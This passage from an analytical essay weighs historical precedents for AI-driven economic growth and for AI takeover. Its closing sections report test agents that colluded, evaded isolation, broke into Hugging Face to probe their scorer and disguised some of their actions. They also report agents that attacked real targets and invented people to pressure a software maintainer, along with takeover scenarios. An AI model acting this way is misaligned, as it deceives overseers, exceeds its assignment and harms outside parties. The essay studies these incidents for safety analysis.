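This is strong evidence against a simple hyperbolic law. World output grew about a hundredfold between 1820 and 2019, so with b at 0.55 the growth rate should have risen about twelvefold. The comparison isn't exact, because Roodman's equation describes total world output, which also depends on population and on poorer countries catching up. But total American output doesn't fit the theory any better. Population growth in the United States fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s, so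 total growth slowed even as the economy became far larger. World growth since 1990 has also been slower than Roodman's model predicts.

The same record is less of a problem for Hanson's view, since he expects growth to be steady within each mode. Growth was slow for centuries under farming, with no sign that industry was coming. But the record does count against his particular fit, in which a gradual transition to industry should still be raising growth rates. And if a mode normally ends after seven to nine doublings of world output, the industrial mode has already lasted longer than that.

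Steady growth is hard to explain, which is a reason to be cautious about assuming it will last. Horii (2025), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, points out that standard models usually produce it only if past ideas help new research to exactly the right degree. Slightly more help makes growth accelerate, and slightly less makes it fade. Roodman likewise argues that economists' models tend to produce steady growth because economists have assumed it.

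*Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds strong evidence across countries and periods that total factor productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year, rather than by a constant percentage. If a productivity index gains 2 points every year, its growth rate is 2 per cent when it stands at 100 and 1 per cent when it reaches 200. Growth can stay near 2 per cent for long only if the yearly gain occasionally increases. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that it did so around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Growth may therefore come in steps, but these are far smaller than Hanson's hundredfold jumps, and the last one helped to sustain American growth without making it explosive.

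Kremer's mechanism suggests a reason why growth stopped accelerating. In his account, new ideas raise output, higher output supports a larger population, and more people produce more ideas. In the past century or so, richer families began to have fewer children, so higher output no longer led to many more people. Governments and firms have partly compensated by paying a larger share of people to do research, but that share cannot rise forever. If AI can do research itself, it could restore the feedback, because higher output would then pay for more AI systems to do research, even without population growth.

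## Would AGI break the pattern of past automation?

AI could restore that feedback only if research and production no longer had to wait for people, and no earlier technology has come close to removing that wait. Past machines took over some of a job's tasks and made the rest more valuable. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because he expected AI to read their scans. There are more radiologists today, and they earn more. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) attributes this to the work radiologists do besides reading scans.

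Suppose a radiologist spends three-quarters of her time reading scans and the rest advising doctors and patients. If a machine reads the scans, she can handle four times as many patients, and each hour of her advice is worth more to the hospital. Whether her colleagues keep their jobs depends on demand for scans. If cheaper scans bring in four times as many patients, the hospital needs as many radiologists as before, but if the number of patients only doubles, it needs half as many. Drivers are in a worse position because, once a car can drive itself, their job has almost no other tasks that could become more valuable, and Jones expects Uber drivers' wages to fall.

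Earlier computers left problem-solving and creative work to people, as Autor argued. AGI, by definition, could do nearly all of that work too, so its economic effect would depend heavily on the few tasks it could not do.

### How one slow task can hold back an economy

A weak link is a task that limits total output no matter how productive the other tasks become. Kremer built a model of economic development on this idea and named it after the O-rings, the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

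In such models, the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is 1 or more, unlimited output of a single task makes total output unlimited. Below 1, every task is essential. The arithmetic is simplest when σ is one half and there are two groups of tasks, those that AI takes over (X) and all the others (Z):

1/Y = a/X + b/Z

Here Y is total output, and a and b are constants that reflect how important each group is. In a competitive market, a group's share of national income equals the percentage by which total output rises when the group produces 1 per cent more. Differentiating the equation gives that share for the first group:

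s = (dY/Y) ÷ (dX/X) = aY/X

Multiplying the original equation by Y gives 1 = aY/X + bY/Z, so the other tasks' share of income is 1 − s = bY/Z. If X becomes infinite while Z stays the same, the term a/X disappears and output rises to Z/b, which equals Y/(1 − s). Unlimited output in tasks with income share s therefore multiplies total output by 1/(1 − s).

Software accounts for about 2 per cent of American GDP. With s at 0.02, unlimited free software would multiply output by 1/0.98, a gain of only 2 per cent. Tasks that earn half of all income would double output, and tasks that earn 90 per cent would raise it tenfold. For other elasticities, the multiple is 1/(1 − s) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ):

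| Income share of the unlimited tasks | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

Jones calculates that replacing all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, would raise GDP by 19 per cent, according to *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a Conversable Economist post by the managing editor of the journal that published his article. This figure matches the second row of the table if σ is 0.2.

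The best evidence for a low elasticity comes from computers. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) notes that a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that pays for computers has fallen from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent. If computing could easily replace other work, firms would have bought so much more of it as it became cheaper that its share would have grown. Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity, σ, at 0.3. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti argue that such estimates are upper limits, because they include firms' ability to hand more tasks to machines.

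The table also holds Z constant, which means the people whom AI replaces do nothing afterwards. This assumption matters more than the choice between 0.2 and 0.5. Erdil and Besiroglu instead assume that these people, and any other resources that AI frees, move to the remaining tasks. If AI takes over 90 per cent of tasks and σ is one half, each remaining task then gets ten times as many workers and machines as before, and output rises a hundredfold instead of tenfold. With this reallocation, the gain from replacing cognitive labour rises from 19 per cent to about 138 per cent.

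Real economies fall somewhere between these extremes. An accountant can retrain as a care assistant but probably not as a surgeon, and an empty office can't be used as farmland. Erdil and Besiroglu also warn that unlimited output is an exaggeration. If AI contributes at most nine times as much as people now do on each task, output can't rise more than tenfold, even if AI can do every task.

### Seventy years of automation

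Jones and Tonetti use the weak-link model to estimate how much automation contributed to American growth. They assume that a firm gives each task to people or to machines, whichever is cheaper. To find out when machines took over, they used Deep Research, OpenAI's AI research tool. They asked it to list tasks that an industry needed both in 1950 and recently, and to estimate how far firms had automated each one by a given date. They call this a "heroic measurement". By this estimate, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. In an average year, firms automated about 1.7 per cent of the tasks that people still did.

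The next step is to separate improvements in machines from improvements in people. Each time a machine takes over a task, the same workforce can concentrate on fewer tasks. With σ at 0.3, this alone would have raised labour productivity in the model by about 1.7 ÷ 0.7, or 2.4 per cent a year. The actual rise was 2.3 per cent, so people getting better at their tasks and all other sources of labour productivity together contributed −0.1 per cent a year. Total factor productivity still grew by 1.2 per cent a year, and that growth must have come from improvements in machines. Since capital earned 35 per cent of income, machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did.

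How much past growth came from automation depends on whether we count the gains made after a machine replaces a worker. Jones and Tonetti show that the replacement itself adds no growth, because a firm switches when the machine costs the same as the worker. The gain comes later, as the machine improves. They calculate that if machines had improved as fast as they did but had taken over no more tasks after 1950, at least 87 per cent of the growth in total factor productivity would have disappeared.

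That percentage is very uncertain. With σ at 0.1, it falls to 57 per cent. If Deep Research overestimated the automation rate by a factor of two, the gap between machines and people shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), a summary of a talk that Jones and Tonetti gave in February, reports that they then attributed around half of past growth to automation and put the gap at 5 points. They labelled the March version preliminary too. The history does support the narrower claim that improving a fixed set of machines would not have been enough, since the model can explain why capital kept its share of income only if automation continued.

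To project the future, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and higher output funds more research. They run a slow simulation, in which AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, and a fast one, in which machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as those in the computer industry.

| | Slow simulation | Fast simulation |
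|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people in yearly improvement | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Economic growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

In the newer fast simulation in Jones's May 2026 slides, growth reaches 7.3 per cent in 2030 and 13.0 per cent in 2040. Both versions start too high, with growth of 4.2 per cent in the March version and 4.7 per cent in the May one, more than twice the long-run American rate. The fast simulation therefore describes the early 2020s poorly, though growth could still accelerate in a similar way later.

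The slow simulation is closer to an explosion than its first few decades suggest. Jones and Tonetti give an approximate formula for the strength of the feedback:

feedback = (0.5 + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ 3

The 0.5 is the percentage by which people improve each year, and the 3 is the economy's initial growth rate in per cent. If the feedback exceeds 1, growth eventually explodes. With a σ of 0.3, an automation rate of 1.7 per cent gives a feedback of 0.98, and a rate of 1.8 per cent gives 1.02. Nobody can measure past automation that precisely, especially with a chatbot's estimates, so we cannot tell from the historical record whether growth will eventually explode. But whether it does makes little difference for a long time. In the slow simulation, even an economy that automates everything and one that never automates the last few tasks look the same for 75 years.

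### Which assumptions drive the result

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) criticises an earlier version of the model, in which output was only 4 per cent higher by 2040. Coey objects that the model treats all ideas alike, so a discovery that improves AI does no more than any other to produce further discoveries. He also objects that it spreads innovation across every task, although companies would have a strong incentive to work on whichever task was holding them back. His third objection is that it bases its estimate of research productivity on the past, even though AI might help scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments.

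Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model, whose numbers would grow with investment. But the model's machines can already replace people completely in any task they do, so digital workers would speed up growth only if they could do tasks that earlier machines couldn't, or improved faster. His point about incentives also needs qualifying, because firms have always had reasons to automate their bottlenecks, and the historical automation rate already reflects their successes and failures. His argument about AI research is harder to answer from history, since no earlier machine did much of the work of designing its successor. Coey acknowledges that suggesting such changes is far easier than building a model with them.

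The blogger Bayesian Investor accepts the model's structure but disputes the timing. In July 2026 he predicted growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, mainly because he expects robots to do general physical work as well as a typical person by about 2030. Human labour would then no longer be the weak link, so the elasticity would not matter much. He adds that the data on past automation end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show what recent AI can do.

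Bayesian Investor is right that the date of the last automated task matters more than the average pace of automation. Jones and Tonetti list jobs they expect people to keep for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor expects AI to surpass people by about 2030 at whichever of these jobs the economy needs to grow. His evidence comes largely from software and other cognitive tests. He assumes these tests will also predict progress in physical work, which is a large assumption given that he says robots are now constrained mainly by hardware. He also expects energy to limit growth once labour no longer does, which would make energy a new weak link.

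### Workers that an economy can build

Erdil and Besiroglu use standard growth theory to argue the opposite. An economy can invest its output in more factories, but it can't quickly produce more adult workers. If AI can do people's jobs, the economy can invest in more workers as well as more machines. Doubling both should roughly double output with existing technology, and the extra AI researchers would also improve technology, so output would more than double. Economists call this increasing returns, and it produces the hyperbolic growth that some see in the ancient record.

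The result survives even though ideas become harder to find. Let β be the percentage by which output rises when machines and AI workers increase by 1 per cent, and r the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research increases by 1 per cent. Growth accelerates if:

β + r > 1

Erdil and Besiroglu take 0.32 as an estimate of r for the United States, so β needs to be only a little above 0.68. Land, energy and other inputs that are hard to produce could account for almost a third of production, and the result would still hold. But this calculation treats β as fixed. If energy is a weak link, its share of income grows as everything else becomes cheaper, and β falls.

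They also calculate how fast the number of AI workers could grow if technology stopped improving. In their model, growth exceeds 30 per cent a year if an AI worker costs no more than $150,000 × i^(10/7), where i is the share of output invested. They estimate that an AI worker would cost about $15,000, based on 2023 computing prices and a guess at the brain's computing power. At that price, the economy would have to invest 20 per cent of its output, which many countries have done.

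The guess about the brain is very uncertain, and an estimate ten times higher would require the economy to invest all its output. Erdil and Besiroglu also leave out robot bodies, although they cite a price of about $100,000 for an industrial robot. If every AI worker needed one, the economy would have to invest 83 per cent of its output. Cheaper chips would help, since the price of computing halves about every two and a half years on their figures, but physical work such as bricklaying would still require robots. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, but caution against confidence in that number.

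Jones and Tonetti's model produces the same explosion once machines do everything, so the theories differ only over how long the last human tasks will hold growth back. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, get a much earlier date by modelling AI research separately, as Coey recommends. In their simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI takes over all software research and just 5 per cent of work in other sectors. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation advances fast enough, but a sceptic would doubt that it will.

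### Coal as a precedent for escaping a limit

Britain went through a similar change when coal freed its output from the limits of its land. Growth sped up even though productivity, in Bouscasse and colleagues' narrower sense, rose only modestly. Labour now limits output much as land did then. If AI could replace labour widely enough, the economy might grow as fast as people could build machines and power stations, even without an extraordinary rise in conventional productivity.

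So far, though, there is no sign that AI is making labour less important to the economy. In Britain, the slow rise in rents showed that land was becoming less important. The equivalent today would be a steep fall in labour's share of income, but that share has not fallen much in the 2020s. In Jones and Tonetti's figures, it dropped from 67 per cent in 2000 to 58 per cent in 2023, but almost all of that period came before generative AI. Labour would also be harder to replace than farmland was, because it has far more uses.

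A better early sign might be labour's share of costs in AI's own supply chain. An AI system that answers customers without human help still depends on people who design chips, build data centres and maintain the electricity supply. If their share of the cost stays high, a larger AI industry will need many more of them. Economists could estimate this share now, one part of the supply chain at a time, without predicting what future AI will be able to do.

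The analogy is more encouraging about growth than about workers' prospects. In it, workers are in the position of the landowners, whose property became less essential. British rents still rose modestly, but most people depend on selling their labour much more than Britain as a whole ever depended on collecting rent.

### The horse

The horse is the usual precedent for a worker that machines replaced in every task. American farms had over 25 million horses and mules around 1918 and only about 3 million by 1960. For most of the nineteenth century, machines had made horses more valuable, because railways carried goods between stations and horses hauled them the rest of the way. Horses also drove many of the threshing machines that put English labourers out of work. Then trucks and tractors took over the pulling, and a horse's work became worth less than the cost of feeding it.

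Mechanization first raised the demand for horses and then destroyed it, and someone who studied the years before 1900 would have had little reason to predict the collapse. Likewise, a century of rising demand for human work does not guarantee another. If AI and robots could do every task for less than a person needs to live on, competition could lower human wages too.

But horses were used for little besides their strength, and they could not learn other work when tractors arrived. People do a far wider range of work, and customers may keep paying for a human nurse, musician or athlete even when a machine is technically as good. The comparison fails most clearly on ownership and politics, because people, unlike horses, can own shares in the companies that make the machines and vote for pensions. Jones points out that if machines could do everything, GDP would be enormous, leaving a great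 deal to redistribute. That wealth would protect people's incomes, though not their wages, only if governments chose to redistribute it or people already owned enough of the machines.

Many outcomes short of the horse's fate are also possible. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, consider scenarios from gradual automation to the complete obsolescence of human labour, and argue that AI will change the value of people's expertise as well as eliminate jobs.

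### What AI can do in 2026

The strongest support for expecting AGI to break the pattern comes from measurements of AI models. METR, a non-profit that tests these models, estimates their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it has a 50% chance of completing. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a horizon of 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. A correction in March lowered recent estimates by up to a fifth. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons longer than that.

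If AI took over tasks across the economy at anything like this speed, an automation rate of 1.7 per cent a year would be far too low. But METR's tasks mostly involve software, and a computer can usually check the result. An AI that succeeds at a task 50 per cent of the time is also a long way from replacing a person. If its failures were independent and nobody corrected them, it would complete a project that required ten such tasks about once in a thousand attempts.

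AI companies have published figures on the automation of AI research, the work that matters most for the feedback. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company added to its software in May. In September Anthropic estimated, using ratings made by its own models, that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an automated research intern, able to do well-defined tasks that would take a researcher a few days. People still had to intervene in over half of its agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

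The weak-link formula shows why such percentages can mislead. With σ at one half, if the 26 per cent of work that Claude leads made up 26 per cent of the research budget, and Claude could do an unlimited amount of it, research output would rise by 35 per cent. If the share were 80 per cent, output would rise fivefold. But the share of code that Claude writes is not the share of research that it can do, just as more code on GitHub did not bring a similar increase in finished software.

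An independent test suggests which tasks might remain for people. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a general limit, but they fit Jones's observation that computers invert matrices very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert.

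### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. The lead author works at METR. Their model starts with algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers can reach the same performance with less computing power. Better algorithms affect the search for further improvements directly, usually by making them harder to find, and indirectly, by producing more capable AI that can help with research. Progress accelerates by itself if:

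direct effect + (effect of algorithms on AI capability × effect of capability on research) > 1

Suppose that 1 per cent better algorithms directly raise the pace of discovery by 0.3 per cent and AI capability by 0.5 per cent, and that 1 per cent more capability raises the pace of discovery by 0.8 per cent. The total effect of the better algorithms on the pace of discovery is then 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7 per cent. This is below 1 per cent, so growth gradually slows. If AI became nearly twice as useful to researchers, raising the 0.8 to 1.5, the total would be 1.05 per cent and growth would speed up.

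To apply this to real systems, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI tests. They calculate that each additional point must make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared. This shortfall is substantial, because over ten points productivity would grow by a factor of 2.4 at 9 per cent and by a factor of 4 at 15 per cent. But they find ample evidence that the gain per point has been rising, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

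The estimate is rough, as they acknowledge, and engineers may misjudge how much AI helps them. It is still more informative than the observation that AI is improving quickly, because AI developers have been adding computing power and staff, which could explain rapid progress even if the feedback were weak. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, and adds that the feedback can become strong enough to sustain itself before anyone sees progress accelerate. If improvements spread between companies, the feedback could also sustain itself across the industry even when no single company's research was enough.

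Full automation of AI research would not guarantee an explosion either. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably produce one. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, an explosion is not guaranteed if each improvement makes the next much harder to find, or if researchers run short of computing power for experiments. A shortage of good training data could also slow the gains.

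Even a successful feedback loop might mainly make AI better at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish these narrow capabilities from the broad ones that the rest of the economy needs. An AI system might become far better at making models cheaper to train without becoming much better at running a hospital or repairing a power line. Economic growth would then accelerate much less than AI research.

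## Does any precedent fit a technology that acts on its own?

Even an acceleration confined to AI research would matter a lot if people could not control the systems it produced. Steam engines and computers offer little guidance on control because neither pursued a goal. A boiler could explode, but it could not plan a way around its owner's instructions. Engineered microbes can spread by themselves, but they cannot plan either. AI agents, programs that choose and carry out many steps towards a goal, can do something closer to planning. People who worry about these agents therefore use precedents in which the other party had its own aims.

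### The gorilla problem

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell asks whether people could stay in charge of their future in a world with machines more intelligent than they are. He calls this the gorilla problem. The human and gorilla lineages split about ten million years ago. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends on human decisions.

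The comparison with gorillas is most persuasive about motives. People endangered gorillas by pursuing farmland, timber and meat, and did not need to hate them to do so. The mountain gorilla population of the Virunga volcanoes grew from about 250 in 1981 to 604 in 2016, but only because people decided to protect it. An AI system with ordinary goals and much greater abilities than humans have could likewise leave people dependent on its choices.

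But AI developers can design their systems, test them and withdraw the ones that misbehave, whereas gorillas had no such control over humans. Human dominance also required more than individual intelligence. People with brains like ours lived in small bands for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed, and they became powerful by accumulating knowledge and cooperating in large numbers. A single clever AI system would start with much of that knowledge, since developers train it on human writing, but it would still need many others to cooperate with it. One case is enough to conclude that a more capable species may come to control others, but not to estimate how likely this is.

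### Conquest by small forces

*Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, uses three early sixteenth-century conquerors to challenge the argument that an AI system would need godlike technology to overpower everyone else. Some sceptics argue this because a new system would begin with almost no money or weapons. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with fewer than 200 men. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized important ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513. Kokotajlo notes that the conquerors mostly fought with swords and that their guns took two minutes to reload.

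He describes conquest as a way of persuading people to obey. The newcomers defeat one rival, gain allies from the victory and use them in the next battle. If a force of 500 kept beating armies its own size and recruited as many fighters as it beat each time, it would number 512,000 after ten victories. The real conquests were messier, but native allies made up 98 per cent of Cortés's army, according to the discussion published with Kokotajlo's talk.

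Scholars of the conquest also emphasize the role of Spain's Indigenous allies. The archaeologist David Carballo, quoted in Discover's *The Fall of the Aztec Empire*, dismisses the Spanish accounts as self-glorifying. Indigenous records suggest that the Spanish depended heavily on the Tlaxcalans and Texcocans, who had their own reasons for fighting the Aztecs. On this view, several Mexican states defeated another in 1521 with help from a small foreign force. This supports Kokotajlo's account of how conquest works but weakens the claim that 500 people overthrew an empire.

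Disease further weakens the Spanish conquests as a precedent. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520 and killed the Aztec emperor Cuitláhuac within months. An epidemic had probably killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac a few years before Pizarro's campaign, and two of his sons then fought a civil war. Kokotajlo replies that disease did not help the Portuguese in Asia, and that the Spanish would have been hugely outnumbered even if it had cut their opponents' strength by 90 per cent. This assumes that disease cannot cut a state's strength by much more than that, but a state that has lost its ruler, its commanders and a harvest may be unable to raise an army at all.

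Historians have disputed even the scale of the Mexican epidemic. *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* points out that it is the best documented case of its kind, so if the usual account were wrong, similar claims about other first encounters would be hard to defend.

The Portuguese case has a different weakness. Sharman argues in *Empires of the Weak* that Europeans had no general military superiority between the late fifteenth and late eighteenth centuries. He says they deferred to the strong states of Asia and Africa, and dominated the sea largely because those states took little interest in it. *Myths of military revolution* adds that Europe's overseas expeditions lacked the innovations that defined its military revolution at home. Albuquerque's success is therefore better evidence about seizing what powerful states neglect than about overthrowing those states.

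Diego Velázquez, the governor of Cuba, may be the most instructive figure on the question of control. He commissioned Cortés's expedition and then tried to cancel it. In 1520 he sent a larger Spanish force to arrest Cortés, who defeated it and recruited most of its men. But Velázquez could not cut off Cortés's food from Cuba, whereas an AI system needs computers and electricity that other people own. Kokotajlo himself expects that an AI takeover would mostly not be military. The analogy is strongest if people keep supplying an AI system because they expect to benefit, as the Tlaxcalans did when they allied with Cortés.

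### Corporations and states

People already live with artificial agents of another kind. Thomas Hobbes described the state as an "artificial man" in 1651, and the political theorist David Runciman compares states and corporations with AI in *The Handover* (2023). A large company can pursue aims that none of its employees hold, act in many places at once and outlive its founders. The comparison is reassuring in one respect, because audits, elections and bankruptcy courts, developed over centuries, usually keep such agents within limits.

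The English East India Company shows how late those limits can come. Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 to trade. In 1757 its army won the Battle of Plassey, helped by a Bengali commander who had changed sides, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect taxes in Bengal. Parliament passed its first major law to regulate the Company's rule in 1773, after a famine that, by most estimates, killed millions of Bengalis. Parliament did not transfer the Company's territories to the Crown until 1858.

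Parliament could legally have abolished the Company at any time in that century, but the government received money from it, and many members of Parliament owned its shares. People may similarly hesitate to switch off a profitable AI system, even if they know how.

The comparison fails mainly because corporations consist of people. A firm with a criminal plan needs employees who will carry it out, and the Company's officials could resign, leak documents or testify to Parliament. A letter between Calcutta and London also took months. Copies of an AI model may all go along with the same plan, and they can act on it within minutes. Courts can fine or imprison the people responsible for an AI system, so company law may help make developers careful, but it cannot deter the system itself.

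### Evolution and AI training

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses human evolution as a model of how AI systems acquire their goals. He compares natural selection with gradient descent, the method developers use to train AI models, which repeatedly makes small changes to a model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. Natural selection favoured whatever helped people's genes to spread. It left people with desires for food and sex that usually had that effect, but it did not make them care about spreading their genes. Once people became capable enough, they invented contraception and artificial sweeteners, which satisfy those desires without helping their genes to spread.

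Soares predicts that when AI suddenly becomes much more capable, its abilities will carry over to new situations but the good behaviour it learned in training will not. He calls this the sharp left turn. He argues that bad reasoning in any field leads to failures that expose it, as when a bridge built on bad physics falls down. Methods of reasoning that survive this correction therefore tend to work in new situations too. An AI system can succeed at everything it attempts while pursuing a goal its developers didn't intend, so its goals get no such correction.

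In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) replies that human abilities grew suddenly for a reason that does not apply to AI. Animals learn throughout their lives, but most of what they learn dies with them, and natural selection changes their genes only slightly in each generation. Human knowledge began to accumulate when people became able to teach much more of it to their children. Gradient descent has no similar loss to fix, because it stores what a model learns directly in the model.

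A simple calculation shows how powerful this mechanism could be. Suppose that each generation discovers 100 useful things and passes on a share p of everything it knows. In the long run, the number of things a generation inherits, K, settles where:

K = p × (K + 100), so K = 100 × p ÷ (1 − p)

A species that passes on half of its knowledge ends up inheriting 100 things, while one that passes on 99 per cent inherits 9,900. So although chimpanzees and whales also learn from one another, human knowledge could grow enormously once humans became much better at teaching.

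Pope also rejects the example of contraception, because people who grow up with contraceptives learn from different experiences than their ancestors did and so are not a single learner whose goals broke down in a new setting. He argues convincingly that the speed of the human transition gives little reason to expect a similar jump during AI training. His reply is less reassuring about goals, because developers reward the behaviour they can measure, and a model may learn to produce that behaviour by means they never wanted, even without a sudden jump in ability.

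### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days' work at OpenAI by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string of data. In an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs, the string cannot be retrieved through the specified flaw, so an agent can pass only by cheating. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Most or all of the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, without its usual filters against hacking.

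OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They had already worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks, but wrongly concluded that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and fail them for cheating. They attacked mainly to find out how the scorer worked. The reasoning they wrote before acting shows that they recognised the attack was outside their assignment.

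Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. About 7 per cent of the records METR examined contained actions the agents had disguised, though every case it found was a small trial. The records were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read most of them. It made errors that they took some time to notice, so METR's counts are approximate. Its accounts of individual agents' reasoning are also less certain than the fact that the attack happened.

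### The British test runs

Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found similar behaviour in a much smaller test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 attempts by seven models at a cybersecurity challenge. In ten of these attempts, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Actions |
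|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These counts give rates of 21 per cent for Mythos 5 and 3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the rates are a poor guide to how often the models would behave this way elsewhere. One Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions, and the runs were not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

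In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and it had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt led agents to conclude that they could not solve the challenge within its rules, but other agents misbehaved even with the instructions they needed. AISI is still unsure when the agents understood that their targets were real.

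The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", recalling the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never intended. The name fits both incidents, since the agents were trying to complete tasks people had given them. The incidents also partly support Soares, because the agents carried their hacking skills into new situations more reliably than they respected the limits of their assignments. But this did not require a sudden leap in ability, and there is no sign that the agents were secretly pursuing goals of their own.

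The Hugging Face incident also weakens Pope's reply a little. One agent that was running out of computing budget passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which then directed hundreds of others. Agents can therefore preserve and share what they learn after training, much as people did when they began to accumulate knowledge. But the notes did not change the underlying models, and they were usable only while the agents had somewhere to store them.

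### How close was this to a loss of control?

Ajeya Cotra's *the hugging face attack surprised me* gives the most alarming assessment by anyone with direct access to the records. Cotra was one of the METR investigators but writes in a personal capacity. She says the incident feels more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She expects that within another six months, agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company. They could then recruit newer models, weaken the company's security, and gain control as the company handed more of its work to AI.

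"Halfway" is hard to interpret when nobody knows how long or difficult the remaining steps are. Cotra's scenario requires agents to hide from people for months, but these agents were trying to fool an automated scorer for a few days. Some volunteered for experiments that ended their runs, which is hard to reconcile with a strong drive to keep operating. A large group of agents stopped at once early on 12 July, probably because some outside process ended their runs, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. Cotra responds that the agents were hardly trying to be stealthy and could have done much better if they had wanted to deceive human investigators.

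The days before the attack are more worrying than how it ended. After a system failure on 4 July, OpenAI found that agents had broken into the software they were using to communicate. It paused some tests and replaced that software on 6 July, which erased the agents' messages. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next day new agents had found another way to communicate. They had no messages from their predecessors, but similar models under similar conditions behaved in much the same way, so stopping one group of agents had not removed the tendency.

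For a lasting loss of human control, agents would have to keep running and keep their access to computing power despite determined efforts to stop them. Neither investigation found this. METR did not examine OpenAI's report that agents broke into more of its own systems after 13 July, or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. AISI's agents did not try to break out of their test environment, and AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the first alert. But AISI warns that several of the agents' attempts came close to succeeding, and that human vigilance stopped them where no reliable technical barrier existed.

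## Is computing a good precedent for genome design?

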